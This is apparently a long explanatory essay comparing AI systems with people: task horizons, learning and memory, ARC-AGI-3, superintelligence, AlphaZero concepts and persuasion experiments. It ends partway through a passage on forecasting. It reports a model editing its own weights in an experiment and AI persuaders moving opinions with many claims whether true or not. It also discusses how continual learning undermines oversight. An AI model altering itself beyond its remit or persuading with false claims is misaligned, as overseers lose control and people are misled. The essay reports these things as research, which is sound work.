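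The 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. It reached 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee (2026) lists these figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and harder ones it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little left to show where its ability ended. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

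The lower figures are more reliable. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new values generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the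 increase between GPT-4 and o1 fell within that 2-to-30-minute range, which makes the recent part of the trend more impressive.

It is more doubtful whether the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of experts, and also draws on limitations that METR itself acknowledges. A program scores every task. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Real projects often have all the complications that these tasks leave out.

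OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 70 per cent of six-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

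The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's tasks and time estimates differ from METR's. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job a manager could hand over. But success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the real-world figures also show rapid improvement, though from a lower starting point.

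### Errors over many steps

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50 per cent success is a low bar, and that nobody has data on horizons at 95 or 99 per cent. (He is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of claims about language models.) METR's curve gives a rough idea of what those horizons might be. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues found, it implies the following:

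| Success rate | Length of task in human time |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 3 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations in or near the region where Fithian found that the time humans take on a task is a poor predictor of difficulty, so the real values could be quite different. But the gap between doing a task sometimes and doing it dependably is clearly large, and it matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to check the result.

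One reason for the gap is that errors compound. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A small improvement in each step can therefore make a much longer task possible.

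With a 99 per cent chance of success at each step, the same calculation predicts that overall success falls to 80 per cent after 22 steps and to 50 per cent after 69, so the 50 per cent horizon should be about three times as long as the 80 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was five times as long, so success falls more gradually with task length than the calculation predicts. One would expect this if tasks of the same length differ in how easy they are to get wrong.

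The calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, which is not always true. In Hu and Lewis's experiment, the Gemma model drifted towards the wrong rule as its mistakes accumulated in the text, so each error made further errors more likely. In other cases, a model corrects its mistakes. If it makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and a task of 100 steps again succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

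Programming makes this kind of correction relatively easy. A failed test shows the model that something is wrong, and it can restore the earlier version and try again. But it can't undo an email it has sent or a payment it has made. Having a model reread its own work also doesn't help if the misunderstanding that caused the error makes the error look correct. Neither the tests nor the copies of Claude that looked for faults caught the 19 regressions in the Bun rewrite.

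Open-ended work may have no test of success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct solutions, but this is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

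## How much does each learn, from how much experience, and what does it keep?

People and models both rely on what they have already learned when they reason, but they learn it from very different amounts of experience. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, therefore limits training text to 100 million words.

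Commercial developers use far more text. The Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained Qwen3, a family of openly available models, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the BabyLM limit, though the word count is only rough because the text covers 119 languages. A 13-year-old at the low end of the range would have heard about a millionth as many words.

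*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gap, with language models typically needing 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children and still doing worse than people on many evaluations. But models can learn from less text than developers typically use, since the competition's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) adds that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, so computation can partly make up for a shortage of text.

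The ratio also compares learners who end up knowing different things. No 13-year-old can write in dozens of languages or answer questions on tax law. Sample efficiency, meaning how well a learner does for a given amount of experience, can only be compared when both learners learn the same thing. Children are clearly far more sample-efficient than standard models at gaining ordinary command of a first language, but there is no human figure for learning the whole contents of Qwen3's training text.

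### Does evolution count as training?

Children are born with some abilities already in place. Others have extended Griffiths's comparison between evolution and training. On this view, a newborn is like a model that has finished its main training, and the words a child hears are like the much smaller amount of data that developers use to adjust the model afterwards. The experience of the child's ancestors takes the place of the trillions of words that the child never hears. Some animals do seem to be born well prepared. A foal can stand and walk within hours, too soon to have learned how by trial and error.

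One problem with the analogy is that the genome is so small. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about 21 times as much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019. Genes can specify how the brain grows and what it learns easily, but they don't have room to list the strength of each connection, so they are more like an engineer's choice of design than a set of trained weights.

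Evolution also gets much less feedback than training does. Training adjusts a model's weights after every batch of text, while natural selection depends on which animals leave descendants, and what an animal learns during its life does not enter its genes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution can hardly have given anyone the knowledge found in books. If a child's inheritance counts as training, so should the decades engineers spent improving the model's design and the explanations and discoveries people had already put into the text it learns from.

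A stronger objection to the raw ratio is that children learn from much more than words. At the earlier estimate of 10 million bits per second, the retina would send the brain about 300 terabytes over 13 years of 14-hour days. Qwen3's training text, at roughly four bytes per token, is about 144 terabytes. The retinal figure is very uncertain, and much of what people see is repetitive, but children still take in a great deal of raw data. However, children who are born blind also learn to speak, so sight can't be the main explanation for how quickly children learn language.

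### How much each can store

Estimates of human memory differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, depending on whether researchers measure what people remember or what the brain could hold. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people remember around a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. He used experiments on how quickly people take in lasting information, for example from reading, and how quickly they lose it, and extrapolated to a lifetime. He also estimated how much people must know to do what they do, and got a similar figure.

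The second approach starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined synapses from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They compared pairs of synapses that linked the same two cells and so should have had the same history. The two in each pair were so similar in size that the researchers concluded synapses could take about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each to store 4.7 bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If all of them worked this way, they could hold 470 trillion bits, or 470,000 times Landauer's figure.

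Both estimates could be right, since they measure different things. Landauer counted only what people had learned, retained and could use. Bartol's measurement implies an upper limit on what the brain could store. Many synapses serve vision, movement and other functions, and the brain may store the same information in many places. Landauer suggested that people can retrieve facts flexibly because the brain has much more capacity than it needs to store them.

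Researchers can measure a model's storage more directly, because they control all its training data. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. They knew how many bits it took to specify each person's birth date, employer and other details, and they found that models could store about 2 bits of such knowledge per weight. This required training on each fact about 1,000 times, whereas a person can often remember a new acquaintance's employer after hearing it once. With 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 1 bit per weight.

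John Morris and colleagues (2025) measured models' raw capacity to memorise. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As they added more strings, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, measured facts that a model could produce when asked.

| Measure | Usable knowledge | Raw capacity |
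| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | about 1 billion bits (Landauer) | up to 470 trillion bits (from Bartol's figure) |
| Model with 8 billion weights | 16 billion bits | 29 billion bits |
| Model with 1 trillion weights | 2 trillion bits | 3.6 trillion bits |

Even the smaller model's capacity is 16 times Landauer's estimate, while the larger model's is less than a hundredth of the synapse-based estimate. Comparing a model's usable knowledge with the brain's raw capacity, or the reverse, can give almost any answer. The model figures also come from experiments on small models, so the figure for a trillion weights is an extrapolation. None of these numbers measures how well a person or model understands the stored information.

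A model can't simply be a copy of its training text. If English carries about one bit per character, a token carries about four bits, so a model that can store 29 billion bits could hold roughly 7 billion tokens word for word, or 0.02 per cent of Qwen3's training text. To predict the rest, a model of that size has to rely on patterns that apply to many passages, such as grammar and common facts.

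### Learning shared between copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, has argued since 2023 that digital systems have a great advantage in how they share knowledge. Many copies of a model can run on different machines with identical weights. During training, each copy computes weight changes from a different part of the data. The software averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one benefits from text that only the others have processed. Hinton compares this to a group of 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

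People have to share what they learn through language, because the connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another. At one bit per character, a sentence of 100 characters conveys about 100 bits. A full copy of 8 billion weights at 16 bits each is 128 billion bits, equivalent to about 1.3 billion such sentences. Most of those bits would be redundant if the receiving machine already had a similar model, but the copy would still convey far more new information than a sentence does.

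Go is an example of how much a system can learn from pooled experience. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. The developers trained a single network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that a deeper search had favoured, and the improved network then played the next games. The system played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Someone who played five games a day for 60 years would finish about 110,000, or one for every 45 that the program played.

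Self-play worked so well because Go has exact rules, which let a computer generate games quickly and determine who won, but nobody can run millions of clinical trials in three days. Sharing what is learned through weights also requires developers to collect the experience and train on it, and any error that training leaves in the weights will be in every copy.

### Learning after training ends

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to compare AI models with people across the whole range of mental abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests from human psychology in ten areas, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

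GPT-5 got 4 of the 10 points for working memory. It got full marks for text, which is consistent with the near-perfect recall that models showed in other tests, but none of the six points for sounds, images and combinations of the two. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, which is tested with tasks such as recalling what happened in a film the user showed the model last weekend, or laying out a balance sheet in the format discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

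Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average hides this zero, because high marks in mathematics make up for having no memory. He recalculates the total with a family of averages that penalise low scores more and more heavily, and GPT-5 falls to 24 per cent. His objection is sound, but the new total is partly arbitrary. One of his averages is the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces the zero with one in a million. That gives a geometric mean of 16 per cent, but one in a thousand would have given about 31. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the ten scores alongside the total.

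Models have this weakness because their weights normally stay fixed after training. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update them centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge after the main training while keeping the old. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new badly damages what the model learned before. This happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and training on new material adjusts them only to reduce errors on that material.

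*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard remedies for forgetting. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, restrict updates to directions that interfere less with earlier tasks, penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks, or set aside separate weights for new tasks. Mixing in old examples can work very well. In one study the paper describes, researchers trained models with up to 10 billion weights on a large body of new text, mixed in a little of the old, and kept forgetting close to negligible. It is harder for a model to add one fact at a time, as a person does during a day, than for a developer to make a planned update like this.

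*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The researchers invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 20 of them in turn. They tested whether the model could recall a fact and whether it could use it, for instance to decide if a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. In one version, they trained the model on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, they used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

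After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 when it had learned from repeated statements, and 46 per cent when it had learned from varied examples. The obvious explanation is that varied examples teach each fact more thoroughly. To check, the researchers taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the two stages separately. These are the percentages of questions about the first fact that it then answered correctly:

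| How it learned the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How much the model forgot depended on how it learned the later facts. Training on repeated statements seems to do more damage to everything the model already knew. The damage wasn't always complete. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact but kept a median of 69 per cent of the increase in the probability it gave to the original statement. People also keep traces of things they can't recall, and usually relearn them faster than new material.

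The models were small and most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, so the rates may differ elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues also gave the untrained model each fact in its prompt, and it answered 91 per cent of questions correctly, though the marking was more lenient. Putting a handful of facts in the context window is simpler and more reliable than changing the weights.

In November 2026 Inc. Russia described Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that uses a second model to turn new information into training material: articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. The researchers tested it on fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have known. With Synapse, Gemma 3 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for one of the best alternatives. But the updated models were sometimes worse at reproducing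 exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database still worked better for those. Nobody has yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received its own weights, software for editing them and a set of graded mathematics answers. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. No independent group had replicated the result by late November.

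If continual learning becomes reliable, it will create a problem for oversight. A released model's benchmark results, security reviews and any outside approval apply to one set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of this certification, rather than the cost of computing, as the main obstacle to learning in use. An inspector who approved a model on Monday would have to decide how much of the approval still applied on Friday. Employers face a similar question with people, but people rarely change overnight, and what one employee learns does not automatically change thousands of others.

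### Notes in place of memory

Most systems in use avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and storing what they learn outside the model. Hou and colleagues describe a shift in research towards this approach. A system can save facts in a searchable memory, build a library of programs that worked, or revise its own written instructions after a failure. When the system needs one of these later, the software puts it back into the context window.

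Earlier systems mostly dealt with a full context window by summarising it, and each summary could lose details, such as why a repair had failed. To avoid this, OpenAI's programming tool Codex lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows. The model can find a requirement or test result from much earlier, even if it is not in its notes.

Such a record partly makes up for the amnesia. A system that had one could probably answer many of the questions about last weekend that GPT-5 failed, though it's debatable whether those answers should earn points. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and external search as workarounds that can create an illusion of general ability. They object that long contexts are expensive, can overload attention and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking up documents can't replace an integrated memory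 of one's own experience.

The last of these objections seems the strongest. A note helps only if the model searches for it at the right moment. Notes work well for a customer's address, but much less well for the judgment an experienced nurse has and could not write down. Recording a hundred similar mistakes doesn't by itself change how a model handles the next case, as practice would for a person. But people can read, correct and delete notes, which they can't do with knowledge spread over billions of weights, so an overseer may well prefer a system that learns through notes, even if it learns less.

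### Learning an unfamiliar game

A separate question is how quickly a model learns something new while its context lasts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of the same name designed to measure this. Each environment is a game with at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to find out what the controls do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

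The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, which serves as a measure of how much experience it needed. Reasoning between actions is free. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes a larger number *a*, it gets

(*h*/*a*)²

of the credit. If people need 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25 per cent, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, and one that takes 60 gets 11 per cent. Later levels, which combine what the player learned earlier, count for more.

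The foundation reported that leading models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's default software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's context management. The default software, called the standard harness, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand of its own that recorded positions, rules and planned moves.

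The foundation also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With OpenAI's context management, all six scores were between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, even with reasoning effort set to "none". This suggests Astra's main difficulty on the standard harness was retaining what it had already worked out.

An earlier experiment supports this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, on the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again each time. It also lost access to its oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from better scores,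 but the foundation's own tests of Astra show the same pattern.

In the highest-effort run with OpenAI's context management, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

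The foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra therefore did not have to beat the best players. But the median excludes people who gave up or got stuck, so the baseline is better than typical human performance. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. The statement that people can solve every environment means that some people solved each one.

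Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost much more. The semi-private set the foundation used has 55 games, according to *Schema* (2026), and the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What earlier training contributes

A low number of actions shows that a player learned the current game quickly, but not how much it already knew. Suppose a developer generates a million puzzle games, trains a model on them and then gives it one more. The model may need only a few moves to recognise which kind of game it is. A person who had never played anything similar would need more, even if they were better at learning.

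*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this had already happened with the two earlier versions of the test. They used fixed puzzles whose solutions a computer can check, so a developer can repeatedly have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful reasoning. The puzzles use numbers to stand for colours. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the foundation's instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that the model's training included material about the test, though not that anyone set out to train for it.

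The third version's designers kept most of the games private and rejected new ones that were too similar to others. To check for similarity, they asked whether one program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. These measures make it unlikely that Astra had memorised the answers, but they can't rule out training on large numbers of similar games, and OpenAI has not published Astra's training data.

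People bring prior experience too. The testers had spent their lives handling objects, and many had presumably played video games. Researchers can't remove that experience or measure it in tokens. The result shows that, after enough training, a model can learn some unfamiliar tasks from less new experience than people need. It doesn't show whether the model has a better method of learning or just more relevant experience. To find out, researchers would need to inspect and limit a model's training data, as the BabyLM organisers do for language, and then test the model on games unlike anything in that data.

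## Could a machine surpass people in kind, or only in speed and scale?

If Astra mastered unfamiliar games quickly only because it had more relevant experience than people, its advantage is scale. A better method of learning would be closer to a difference in kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar distinction for whole minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms a superhuman mind could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything today across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

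Models that write faster than people read, and the 64 copies of Claude behind the Bun rewrite, are modest steps towards speed and collective superintelligence. Quality superintelligence is harder to define, and Bostrom explains it by comparing species. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still presumably not discover quantum physics, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees. If human brains can do things that no amount of extra speed would let a chimpanzee do, some other mind might surpass people in the same way. Bostrom adds that each of the three forms could eventually create the others, so all three might achieve the same things.

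### Can people understand anything that has an explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be superior to people in quality. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone or anything can understand. He draws on Alan Turing's 1936 description of a universal machine, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that thinking is a kind of computation. On this view, an alien or a machine that understands a theory is also performing a computation, and a person could carry out the same one, using paper and computers to make up for slow thinking and a small memory. Deutsch thinks that if some truth stayed out of reach even then, people would have to regard the world as inexplicable, much as believers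 in the supernatural do.

One weakness of Deutsch's argument is that a person can run a program without understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, although he doesn't know a word of the language. A defender of Deutsch can reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. But the man himself still doesn't, so he is no better able to judge whether the answers are true.

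Lifetimes are also short. A person who carried out one step per second for 80 years without sleeping would complete about 2.5 billion steps. A chip running at two billion cycles a second completes that many cycles in just over a second. People usually avoid this problem by compressing what they learn, which is how a student can master in a year mathematics that took a century to develop. But whether an explanation can be compressed that far depends on the subject, and Turing's result doesn't guarantee it. The table of shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube, for example, works but has little structure to learn. Deutsch could fairly say that such a table isn't an explanation, so there is nothing in it to understand. Even so, a machine could act very effectively on knowledge that nobody can explain.

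Universal computation is also not enough for the argument on its own. A home computer from the 1980s is universal in Turing's sense (leaving aside its limited memory), but nobody has written a program that makes one invent scientific theories. Deutsch therefore needs a separate premise, that the human ability to create explanations has no limit. The best evidence for this premise is that science has explained things evolution never prepared people to understand, such as the inside of stars, but that doesn't prove the ability is unlimited.

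The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are things the human mind cannot understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys cannot grasp the idea of an electron, and he sees no reason why people should be the first animals without such gaps. His main candidate for a human gap is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and observing neurons never reveals consciousness. McGinn thinks consciousness has a natural explanation, which a different kind of mind might find easy to understand.

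Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys don't even understand the question about electrons, while people can state the questions that are supposedly beyond them. Language lets people build new concepts out of old ones with no obvious limit. This weakens the comparison with monkeys, although people may be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer.

Deutsch has the better case that people could understand any truth given unlimited time and memory, since nobody has produced a clear counterexample. But he doesn't show that a person can understand every explanation within a lifetime, and in practice nobody now alive could learn an explanation that takes 300 years. One way to investigate this is to take a machine that is clearly better than people at something and try to teach its knowledge to the best human students.

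### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. AlphaZero's network represents a board position as long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than along those it rejected. For each pattern, they chose the version that fitted with the fewest non-zero numbers. They treated each pattern as a concept and collected positions in which it was prominent.

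Most of these concepts never reached a human player. Schut and colleagues first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, then tested it on new positions to see whether the concept could be taught. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. About 18 in every thousand concepts passed both tests.

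Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated moves, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's choice rose from 0 to 42 per cent for one player, and from 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44 per cent for the others.

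In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn in front of the enemy king into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed the king, which made it possible several moves later to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players know about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, but combining them in a slow plan that ignores the usual rule about the value of the pieces was new. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often differs from people in this way, using much the same elements, such as space and the safety of the king, but giving them different weight.

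The gains are encouraging but small in absolute terms. Three of the players had 12 puzzles per test and the fourth had 16, so the percentages mean that the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so part of the improvement could have come from practice or from an easier second set. One grandmaster also failed to apply a concept he was taught, playing for space while behind in material. He found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on it, but after the lesson he rejected the right move in a new one because the opponent could hold on to the extra material.

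Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The grandmasters saw only the few concepts that another program had been able to learn from examples. The other 97.6 per cent might be easy for people to learn, impossible for them, or not concepts at all. The experiment does show that some superhuman knowledge consists of ideas that experts can learn in a limited time. It also suggests that AlphaZero's capacity for calculation can't be passed on in the same way. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero can choose plans that need more calculation, while people with limited time often prefer a safer move. A grandmaster can borrow the idea of a slow queen sacrifice, but still has to work out whether it is sound in the position on the board.

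### How much room is there above trained people?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against comparing AI with an unaided brain, because human ability has always included tools. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them vastly more power over their surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

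Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines have surpassed people at chess, where speed matters so much that a person paired with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But this example reveals a problem with comparing people who use AI to AI alone. People who use an AI system can always copy its answer, so they can never do much worse than the system. A tie therefore doesn't show whether the person contributed anything, which matters if the person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

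Their more testable claim is that few real tasks resemble chess. They think that in many fields trained people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, the error that remains because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stress the self-interest condition, and complain that earlier tests of persuasion asked participants to sacrifice nothing or only to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

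#### Persuasion

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a set of four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. This is how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

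| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without these limits | about 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved too little to rule out chance. Limiting the AI made much more difference. It normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

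The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was limited, and across all groups the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones. The AI clearly outperformed trained people here, but apparently because it could write more in the same time. In Bostrom's terms this is an advantage in speed, and there was no sign that the AI's arguments were better. The rules also slowed the human debaters, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A debater with an AI assistant might well have matched the AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

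In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The money was real, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said they would discount tests like this. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations. Nobody in these experiments had to act against their own interests, so the prediction as worded remains untested. But the broader claim that AI can do little better than trained people looks wrong for written persuasion.

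#### Forecasting

Forecasting is a fairer test of irreducible error, because one can write down what that error is. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

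*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

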